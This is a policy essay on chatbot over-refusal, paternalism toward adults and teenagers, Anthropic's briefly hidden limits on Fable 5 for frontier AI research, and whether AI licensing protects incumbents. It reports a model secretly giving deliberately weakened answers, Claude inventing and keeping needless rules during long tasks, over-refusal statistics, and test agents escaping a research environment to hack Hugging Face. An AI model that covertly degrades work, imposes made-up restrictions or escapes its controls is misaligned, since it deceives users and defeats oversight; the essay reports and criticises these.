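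Anthropic's tests also show the trade-off at step 4. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful test prompts and refused 0.01% of benign ones. With the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the figures were 98.51% and 0.49%. If these rates held for the imaginary million requests, the claude.ai version would stop one or two more harmful requests and refuse about 4,800 more harmless ones. The actual rates would differ because Anthropic picks benign test prompts that touch on sensitive subjects, while most people ask about other things.

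### Whether over-refusal has fallen

Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless prompts that sound dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two such tests. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for XSTest and found that a main cause of false refusals was models reacting to particular words. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

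*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of the latest models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that they made hardly any errors on the classic over-refusal sets. This result covers only the refusals that models learn in training, because the researchers logged blocks by the companies' classifiers separately.

The companies' own figures are low too, but they don't fall steadily. In 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the refusal rate on benign prompts at 0.05% for Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1. The rate then rose to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, whose refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. By June 2026 the rate was 0.35% for Opus 4.8 and 0.01% for Fable 5. Because Anthropic changes its test prompts from time to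 time, these figures don't establish a trend. They show only that the rates have stayed below half a percent on the bare model.

Fable 5's 0.01% refusal rate probably leaves out its most common restriction, rerouting requests to Opus 4.8, because those requests still get an answer. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it didn't say how many of those sessions were harmless. On Terminal-Bench, a test of real-world programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and were finished by Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, while Mythos 5, which ran without the safeguards, scored 88%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

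Later releases have reduced such refusals somewhat. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, screens requests in two stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends any that look suspicious to a second check. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did. But in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 still described additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

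Unnecessary refusals also persist in law, at least in small models that an office can run on its own computers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that such models refuse more harmless requests when the prompt mentions a criminal-law setting, and that claiming legal authority can increase refusals further. It cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where telling a model that the work is authorised increased refusals. These claims may backfire because the extra words about crimes and warrants make the request look more dangerous, or because the models were trained on too many examples of attackers pretending to be the police.

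Political requests are a milder case. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with paired prompts from opposing sides of 150 topics, and it refused more of them than other recent Claude models did. Most refusals were responses to requests for a one-sided persuasive essay or for the model's endorsement of a position. The model usually wrote a short outline followed by counterarguments, or a balanced overview, instead. In most cases it did this for both sides, so the refusals aren't evidence of partisan bias. But someone who wants the strongest case for closing the border would get a weaker case, along with objections they didn't ask for.

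A test that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss replies that hedge or leave out key details. One judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* rates such replies 2 on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that also blocks related safe requests or scolds the user. As outright refusals disappear, more of the remaining over-refusal is likely to be at level 2, where it's harder to count.

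Refusals have also become more informative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 72% of them were the same one-sentence apology. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. When a model has misread a request, the user can learn from the reason what to clarify.

### What developers promise adults

OpenAI publicly emphasizes people's freedom to decide for themselves, saying in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Heise's *Model Specs*, a German news article, reports that OpenAI had recently removed the notices telling ChatGPT users that they were entering sensitive territory. OpenAI's models still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

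The promise not to impose arbitrary restrictions excludes little, because almost nobody thinks their own restrictions are arbitrary. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists more specific goals, including preventing serious harm "to users or others" and keeping the company's licence to operate. A single refusal can protect users from their own choices, other people from harm, and OpenAI itself.

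Anthropic's constitution for Claude also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, judging by the provisions mentioned in Claude's system card. But the company sometimes overrides the user's judgement, as with its rule on illegal drugs. Mythos 5 tends to help when it judges that someone will take a drug regardless. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added an instruction on claude.ai to refuse specifics such as doses, timing and drug combinations, even when the user says they want to reduce harm. The model may still give information that could save a life in the moment.

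Claude.ai is open only to adults, so this is paternalism in the strict sense, insofar as Anthropic's reason is the user's own safety. One defence is that a chatbot can't tell whether the person is addicted or already intoxicated, and a confident wrong number could kill someone. But a person who is going to take the drug anyway may now have to guess. Evidence on whether fewer people come to harm would settle the question. Anthropic reports that the instruction greatly improved the model's behaviour on its test, but the test measures whether the model follows the rule, not what happens to the people who ask.

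Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers counted it as an improvement that Mythos 5 was more likely than its predecessor to refuse to give advice on electrolytes for keeping a friend with bulimia safe. They may have worried that the "friend" was the user, or that the advice would make purging seem manageable. But some people who ask do have a friend with bulimia and are trying to look after her.

### Teenagers and people in distress

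The objection to paternalism is much weaker for minors, and companies restrict them more openly. Anthropic bars them from claude.ai and requires businesses that serve minors with its models to add safeguards. OpenAI admits teenagers but treats them differently from adults. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (Dicki, 2026) reports that the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025, with input from the American Psychological Association. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* lists four: put safety ahead of competing values, steer teenagers towards support in the real world, talk to them like teenagers, and be open about what the assistant is.

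To apply these rules OpenAI has to know who is under 18, so it introduced a classifier that predicts a user's age. The classifier makes the same two kinds of error as any other filter. Suppose a tenth of a million users are teenagers, and the classifier recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would leave 10,000 teenagers under the adult rules and put 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults under the teenage ones, so a third of the people it treats as minors would be adults. That share is far lower than in the example with harmful requests, because teenagers are much more common than people who want to do serious harm. A company can let the misjudged adults prove their age, but then they have to hand over an identity document or something like it.

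The case for protecting adults in distress starts with the fact that wrongly answering can do far more harm than wrongly refusing. A novelist who can't find out from a chatbot how many pills would kill her character loses a detail in a book, but a suicidal woman who gets the answer may die before the crisis passes. She is also unlikely to turn on a protection when she needs it. If adults can turn the protection off, she could do so that same night. Making the change take effect after a day or two would reduce that danger while delaying the novelist only a little. A soft paternalist could accept both the protection and the delay.

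In many of the worst failures, the chatbot says something harmful rather than withholding information. Anthropic's reviewers found that in conversations about self-harm, Mythos 5 suggested substitutes such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, a technique that clinicians dispute, and sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had been too ready to agree with people who said that nothing would ever change. Such responses make a vulnerable person's situation worse, and a company that corrects them is fixing its own product rather than interfering with that person's choices.

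The correction also seems to cause few problems for other users. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time on claude.ai. Refusals of harmless questions on the subject rose from 0% to 0.45%. The margins of error are wide (14 percentage points for the 58% figure), and Anthropic ran and graded the tests itself. Still, it is hard to object to such a large improvement with so few added refusals, and critics of paternalism would do better to focus on the rule about drug doses.

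### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The most disputed safeguard of 2026 limited how much Anthropic's Fable 5 would help people develop frontier language models, and had nothing to do with vulnerable users. When Anthropic released the model, it described the limits in a paragraph of the system card. They covered work such as building the systems for a model's initial training, spreading that training over many computers and designing specialised chips. Anthropic didn't mention these limits in the launch announcement, where it discussed the other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of those rerouted a request.

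*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, in Fortune) reported that under the new limits, the model would give deliberately weakened answers without users knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the methods as changing the user's request and "steering", or altering the model's internal calculations while it runs. Some early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, although Anthropic says it tracked this problem before launch.

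The reaction came within hours:

- Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, was appalled that his access to a leading model could be cut back "in an under the table fashion". He called Anthropic anti-science, and therefore also anti-safety.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that the policy made the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies look much more respectable.
- Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would advance anyway, he argued, and power would become more unequal.
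- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with few false alarms. It rewrote the system card on 11 June, and flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests do. Simon Willison, a programmer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal entirely.

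Anthropic says the limits protect the public. In the revised card, it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. The word paternalism doesn't fit here, because users don't need protection from their own training pipelines. Anthropic's worry is coherent, but the classifiers restrict people based on the kind of work they do, regardless of how careful they are. Cautious and reckless rivals therefore get the same treatment, while Anthropic exempts itself.

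Anthropic also benefits directly when its competitors work more slowly. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the revised card. According to the LessWrong commentary, a company can legitimately refuse to help its rivals, even for partly commercial reasons, but the concealment was a serious mistake.

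That distinction seems right. A researcher who gets an open refusal can ask another model, write the code herself or complain. If she gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may spend a week looking for the fault in her own work, unaware that she has a reason to go elsewhere. She also can't report a false alarm she doesn't know about, so Anthropic's claim that there were very few is hard for outsiders to check. Unlike a refusal, the hidden limits misled paying users about the help they were getting.

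Anthropic did disclose the policy, though on one page of a 319-page document that few customers will open. It also has a point that visible limits are easier to probe. But that argument would apply more strongly to pathogens and cyberattacks, where the attackers are more dangerous, and Anthropic told users every time it applied limits in those areas. If visible limits were workable there, it's hard to see why frontier AI research needed secret ones. Visible limits do have a drawback, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

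In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for the quick fix but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. In late November, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also does contract work for Anthropic, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research at every stage, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report. Another founder, Jake Kozloski, said that Claude had quietly added rules to his matchmaking software that made it ignore users' preferences about skin colour.

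Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work, but conceded that it had weakened answers during Fable 5's first two days. He blamed the new complaints on an excess of caution, as Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) translates it. He said that during long tasks Claude makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in several models and in its own internal work, and it advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and delete the unnecessary ones. If Arbus is right, XSTest and similar tests can't detect this form of over-refusal, because it appears only after hours of work, not in reply to a single prompt.

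The evidence for sabotage is thin. Some of it is Claude admitting a mistake when a user confronted it. Drew Breunig, another founder, told critics that this proves nothing, because chatbots apologise almost regardless of whether they did anything wrong. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it limited the AI-research abilities of a later model, Fable 5.2, and says this makes the model less capable without secretly spoiling anyone's work. A user with a broken training run can't tell from the output alone whether the cause was limited ability or sabotage, and before June most users would have had no reason to wonder.

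## How licensing could protect established companies

When Anthropic limited the help that Fable 5 gave to rival developers, those developers could still switch to another model or write the code themselves. A government licensing requirement would remove such options, because building or releasing a model without permission would be illegal. Critics argue that this would protect the companies already in the lead.

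### What the 2023 proposal would license

The proposal Howard attacked comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they didn't necessarily all agree with every claim in it. They worried about models that could, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and they described three ways to get developers to follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, an authority could punish violations, or the government could require a licence beforehand.

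The licence might apply at either of two stages, or at both:

- To release a frontier model widely, a developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The suggested standards include checking for dangerous capabilities, letting outside experts examine the model, and monitoring it after release.
- To train such a model in the first place, a developer might have to protect it against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

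A licence to train is more intrusive, but the paper gives several reasons for considering it. Thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use and test models internally long before the public sees them, and a developer may never intend to release some models. There are also precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights and most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens have to register with the government.

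Anderljung and colleagues were more hesitant about licensing than their critics sometimes suggest. They thought it was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also anticipated most of the objections, including that hasty rules could lock in outdated practices and hold up safety research, and that an agency that knows less than the companies could end up captured by them. Their remedies included subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before regulators may take jobs in the industry. They conceded that even an expert regulator can increase the power of incumbents, and said that the licensing system should be designed to "actively" combat this. Whether it could do so depends on how a licence would help those companies.

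### Why a company might welcome a burden

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them. The American oil industry, for example, had secured import quotas that cost the country $5 billion or more a year. Stigler argued that the industry hadn't sought cash instead because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer who built a refinery. Limiting newcomers avoids this problem, so he predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

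Stigler's article is closely identified with regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it. An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler "overclaims" when he says that regulation generally serves the industry. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a weaker version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that improve health or safety can still reduce competition. This weaker version is enough for critics of AI licensing, because it can hold even if no company asked for the rule.

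A company may want a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, examined how a firm can gain by making business more expensive for its competitors. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), they point out that this strategy is more credible than the better-known one of predatory pricing, or selling below cost until a competitor gives up. It can work even if the rival stays in business, and it doesn't require the attacker to dominate the market already.

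For example, suppose a licence costs a company with $50 billion in revenue $5 million a year. If the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it breaks even once the licence brings it

$5 million / 0.20 = $25 million

in additional sales, or 0.05% of its revenue. Keeping a single moderately successful startup out of the market could easily be worth more than that. This gives large AI companies an incentive to favour licensing, but it's no evidence that any particular company has acted on it.

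A rule's details sometimes show whom it was meant to help. In the early 1930s, according to Stigler, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more. Equally heavy trucks do the same damage to a road however many stations they serve, but only those serving two or more competed with the railways. This suggests checking whether exemptions from AI licensing depend on how dangerous a model is or on whether it competes with established companies' products.

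### The cost of complying

Large firms can spread the fixed part of a regulatory cost over more sales. If F is the fixed cost of complying, R is a firm's revenue and v is the cost that rises with each dollar of revenue, then

burden as a share of revenue = F/R + v

Only the first term depends on the size of the firm. Lawyers, test reports and a secure building might cost about the same however many customers a model has, whereas the cost of watching for misuse grows with use. Suppose F is $5 million a year. (This is a made-up figure, since nobody knows what a licence would cost.) Leaving out v, which is the same for everyone, the burden would be:

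| Annual revenue | Without an exemption | If firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

A cost that is minor for the largest company could ruin the smallest one, and a startup with no revenue would have to pay it with its investors' money. The exemption caps the burden at 1%, but a firm that grows past $500 million suddenly owes the full amount. A fee that rises gradually could make that increase less abrupt.

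The figures depend on whether the government licenses companies or individual models, which Anderljung and colleagues leave open. A large company that releases ten models a year would pay ten times if each model needed a licence but only once if the company did, so small developers with a single model should prefer licences for models.

An exemption based on revenue could cover a company that has few customers but builds a dangerous model. An exemption based on computing power tracks the danger more closely, but it protects small developers less as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models much as aircraft are certified, cites a forecast for models with the capabilities expected at its threshold. Training one cost over $150 million when the plan appeared, and was forecast to cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If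 the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up, as Altman said might be necessary, its rules would reach developers with very little money. If it didn't, more and more of the models it worried about would be exempt.

At the frontier, F would be small compared with what developers already spend. *Certified Safe* projected that a single frontier training run would cost a billion dollars by 2027 if trends held, so a $5 million licence would add half a percent. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training is expensive and serving one more customer costs little. Anton Korinek was also a leading contributor to the licensing proposal. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. For a developer who adapts an existing open-weight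 model for $1 million, the same licence would multiply the cost by six.

Requiring licences only for frontier models would add little to existing market concentration. If the requirement spread to less capable models, it would damage the part of the market where competition works. The size of F may not matter to publishers of open-weight models, because they can't control the copies.

### Waiting for approval

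Regulatory delay also adds costs. Stigler cites a study that found prices were 5 to 6% higher for natural gas sold across state lines because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay.

Even a short delay could matter for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the most capable model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. When the United States introduced approval for new drugs in 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to reject an unsafe one, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Sixty days is longer than a typical AI model's lead, and the lead could change three or four times in 180 days.

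A review that delays every frontier model equally doesn't by itself favour established companies, because the models still reach the market in the same order. Developers of exempt models behind the frontier would gain time to catch up. But an established company can keep selling its last approved model during the review, while a newcomer has nothing to sell. A startup that spends $10 million a month would also use up about $60 million during a 180-day review.

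New firms may also have to wait longer for approval. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that in product approval, firms with many products tend to get faster decisions and have to provide less evidence. This can be reasonable, because an agency learns which firms it can trust, but a new firm has had no chance to earn that trust. A newcomer with a seven-week lead over an incumbent would lose it if its approval took eight weeks longer.

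A fixed deadline for decisions would limit the harm from delays, but it would also tempt a hurried agency to approve or reject models it hasn't understood.

### Standards, expertise and discretion

Someone has to decide what a safe developer does, and existing developers know the most about it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies try out safety practices, which could become standards and later legal requirements, with academics and consumer representatives also taking part. This is a natural way to learn what works, but it can turn practices that suit the first companies into obligations for everyone after them. For example, a company that runs its model as an online service can promise to watch for misuse and cut off offenders. If that becomes the standard, it excludes publishers of open-weight models, even if a different precaution would have made their models equally safe.

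The plan in *Certified Safe* could create a similar problem. The regulator and the applicant would jointly write the requirements for each new model, so the first applicants would influence what later ones have to prove. Publishing every draft and letting competitors and independent researchers object to it would help.

An agency also needs people who can check the companies' work. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with 9% of people with doctorates generally. It notes that few models would be under review at any one time, and suggests that the agency could bring in academics or use automated tests from the developers it trusts most. Using developers' tests seems unwise, because a newcomer would have to pass tests written by its competitors, who might honestly believe that the dangers their own models avoid are the ones that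 matter.

Finally, licensing gives officials discretion over who may enter the market. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) draws on its author's experience as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has issued more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In his experience, licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters originally accepted duties to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, but over time the industry got these duties weakened or removed. Licensees turned the economic power their licences gave them into political power, which they used to keep their advantage.

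This is valuable testimony from someone who ran such a system, but radio is an unusual case. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so each licence shuts somebody out. AI licences wouldn't have to be scarce. Officials would have much less power if the law required them to approve every applicant who passed published tests than if they could consider whether the country needs another AI company. The former chairman wants a new agency and enforceable standards, but no licences. He cites the Tickle Me Elmo toy, which had to meet FCC limits on its radio signals, though nobody told its makers how to design it.

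### Airlines, drugs and privacy law

Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator and textbook example of capture, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. There was demand for new service, as airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the Board's authority, could charge much lower fares. Stigler gives similar evidence from trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications came in each year. He also says that the power to insure new banks let federal officials cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%.

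However, the Board controlled fares and decided whether the public needed another airline. A separate agency licensed airlines for safety. When Congress ended the economic controls in 1978, the safety licences stayed in place and many new airlines still started flying. The airline case is therefore strong evidence against letting officials ration entry, but much weaker evidence against safety licensing. It supports a narrow statute that forbids the AI agency from considering the state of the market.

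Drug approval is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. The clinical trials for a drug can together take as long as a decade. Peltzman's view, as Conversable Economist reports it, is that large companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can. He says the same of the banking rules that the United States adopted in 2010, after which many small banks disappeared. (Small American banks had already been disappearing for decades, so it's hard to tell how many of them the rules drove out.)

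A comparison with drug regulation should include its benefits. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Requiring toxicity tests would have been worthwhile even if it had put some small drug makers out of business. The case for AI licensing is harder to assess because the disasters it is meant to prevent are still largely forecasts.

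Drugs and AI models also differ in how long they earn money. A patent can protect a drug from copies for years after its approval, which gives the company time to recover the cost of a long review. A leading AI model keeps its lead for only weeks. Review on the scale of drug trials would therefore come close to banning the sale of the newest models, for large companies as well as small ones.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows that a rule can increase market concentration without requiring licenses. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other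 vendors. Most of this had faded by the end of the year, although the effect persisted in advertising. The timing makes it plausible that the law caused the initial change. Vipra and Korinek report that some analysts think the law helped the largest technology companies because they can more easily afford to comply.

The websites' behaviour also suggests a way licensing could entrench large companies that the formula leaves out. Customers who worry about breaking a rule may choose a famous supplier even when a small one complies fully. A hospital or bank might do the same when choosing an AI model. Exempting startups from licensing would then make things worse, because the customer would see that the large company has a licence and the startup doesn't. A cheap voluntary certificate for small developers might help.

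### The "DMV for AI"

The argument about incumbents was in the news again in August 2026. On a podcast he co-hosts, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, had repeated his accusation that Anthropic was using fear to obtain regulation that only it could easily comply with. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that this began.

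Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X that the effect of regulation "really depends" on its content. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this on the computing power it requires. He said open-weight models only partly solve that problem because running them also requires computing power.

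Sacks answered that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences and is known for its long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't accept the same constraints.

Amodei's argument about exemptions is stronger than Sacks's. If a rule doesn't apply to small companies, its paperwork can't bankrupt them, and Sacks's reply about queues doesn't address this. But the exemptions wouldn't necessarily protect a startup that tries to build frontier models, since it would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic. They also don't determine who would write the standards or staff the agency.

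The DMV is a poor example of an agency that protects incumbents. It's slow, but it licenses practically anyone who passes a simple test, and nobody thinks it exists to shield experienced drivers from competition. A slow but impartial AI agency would be annoying, and its delays could be expensive when leads last seven weeks, but it would differ from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established airlines from competition.

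Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, thinks industry and competition can survive safety rules. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety, labour and liability laws. He grants that chains probably comply more easily than family restaurants do, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules. He also says regulation isn't the main reason the car industry is concentrated, and points out that some of China's AI laws, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones.

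The restaurant example shows that permits and competition can coexist where opening a business is fairly cheap, but developing frontier AI is expensive. Cars are a closer comparison because developing one also takes enormous investment. But American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the government checks and orders recalls afterwards. Kahn's example therefore supports binding safety standards more than licensing.

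### Whether a licence would stop dangerous developers

These concerns may not matter if licensing doesn't work, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Malicious developers can ignore the law, so a government would have to monitor data centres to find them. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, took 384 chips and 60 days to train. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the cost at under $1 million, though at the highest rental price they quote it would have been about $2.3 million.

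On their view, licensing would buy a few years at most before too many people could afford such models for anyone to police them. They also think the resulting concentration would create or worsen five risks:

- A security flaw in one popular model would expose thousands of applications at once.
- Job applicants whom one model rejects would be rejected everywhere, if all employers used that model.
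- A few companies would set the boundaries of acceptable speech.
- The opinions their chatbots express could influence people on a huge scale.
- The companies would gain even more power over regulators, and could dismiss critics as outsiders without expertise.

A few years could help a lot if researchers used them to develop vaccines or repair vulnerable software. A million-dollar training run is easier to hide than one at the frontier. *Certified Safe* describes secret frontier training as a fairly manageable problem because few data centres can handle it and the computing costs are high. Licensing might therefore work reasonably well for the newest models but badly for anything a few years old.

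Critics say that licensing would be unenforceable and that it could protect established companies from competition. Despite the apparent tension, these complaints can both be true because they concern different developers. A startup needs investors, business customers and a bank account, so it can't operate illegally for long, but a criminal group or a foreign government can. In the worst case, licensing would keep out law-abiding competitors and miss the dangerous developers. This is a good reason not to license models that are already cheap to train, where startups are numerous and enforcement is weakest.

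### Regulating use instead of development

Howard would regulate "usage, not development", an approach he credits to the policy analyst Alex Engler. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it can't cause harm until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that developing a model can't be a harmful activity, and that the law should hold people responsible for what they do with it, just as we punish a blackmailer and not the manufacturer of the computer used to type the threat.

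This rule would let a small developer train and publish a model without asking anyone for permission. Howard would still require safety audits before people connect AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure. He says in a footnote that we don't need to ensure safety at the point of development, but he doesn't tell developers to ignore ethics.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was using the agents. If testing a model is part of developing it, then development harmed an outside company and Howard's premise is false.

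Howard could reply that running a model already counts as using it. The agents were connected to computers on which they could act, and by his definition a model becomes more than arithmetic at that point. I think this reply would succeed as a matter of definition, but it would remove much of the practical difference between regulating use and licensing development. A law on use would have to cover a company's private tests and any training in which the model takes real actions, which is largely what Anderljung and colleagues wanted a development licence to cover.

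Regulation still wouldn't have to take the form of a licence. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced tighter test environments and closer monitoring, according to Kahn. A law could require precautions like these from anyone who gives a powerful agent access to tools, and punish companies that neglect them. Someone who fine-tunes a small translation model wouldn't have to do anything. A rule about a hazardous activity can be easier on small developers than a licence to train, because most of them don't engage in that activity.

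Theft is harder for Howard to deal with. We require people who store explosives to lock them up, even though explosives in storage hurt nobody, so it wouldn't be enough for him to say that only the thief's use of a stolen model does harm. Howard himself predicts that people will use bribery and blackmail to get powerful models, which is a good argument for making their developers guard them.

Holding people liable afterwards also works badly when the damage is enormous. A company with $20 million in revenue can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Lawmakers could make it buy insurance, but then it would have a large fixed cost again, and an insurer might demand much the same tests as a licensing agency.

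Rules on how AI models are used can also favour incumbents. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to put the duties for general-purpose AI on the businesses that build products with a model instead of on the company that supplies it. A firm with twenty employees that sells scheduling software to hospitals would then have to pay the cost of compliance, while the company that made the underlying model would pay nothing.

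## What laws and bills demand of small and open developers

Whether safety rules shut out small companies depends on how legislators word them, and by December 2026 there was plenty of wording to check. California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules for developers of the most powerful models, and several bills were circulating in Congress. Critics often call such measures licensing, but the duties in them are of quite different kinds:

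- Disclosure. A developer has to publish its safety plans or report accidents, and no official has to approve what it writes.
- Auditing. Outsiders examine the developer or its model. A bad result may or may not have legal consequences.
- Blocking. An official or a judge can stop a model, but the developer can go ahead until they do.
- Licensing. The developer can't go ahead until an authority agrees.

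An easy way to tell blocking from licensing is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing. Under a blocking power the model comes out, and under a licensing rule it doesn't. An understaffed office would therefore hold up every applicant for a licence, but it wouldn't delay anyone if it only had the power to block. (It might also let a dangerous model through.)

### Four measures and their thresholds

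The thresholds in this table count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual steps of arithmetic in training a model.

| Measure and status | Whom it covers | Main duties | Prior permission | Open weights | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOPs at a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care against disasters, yearly audit, incident reports | No, but releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have been illegal | No exemption; the developer also answered for most modified copies | Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; Elon Musk of xAI in favour; OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
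| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train with over 10²⁶ FLOPs; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No | Same duties as for closed models | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and faster incident reports | No | Same duties as for closed models | Anthropic and OpenAI supportive; the investors Andreessen Horowitz against |
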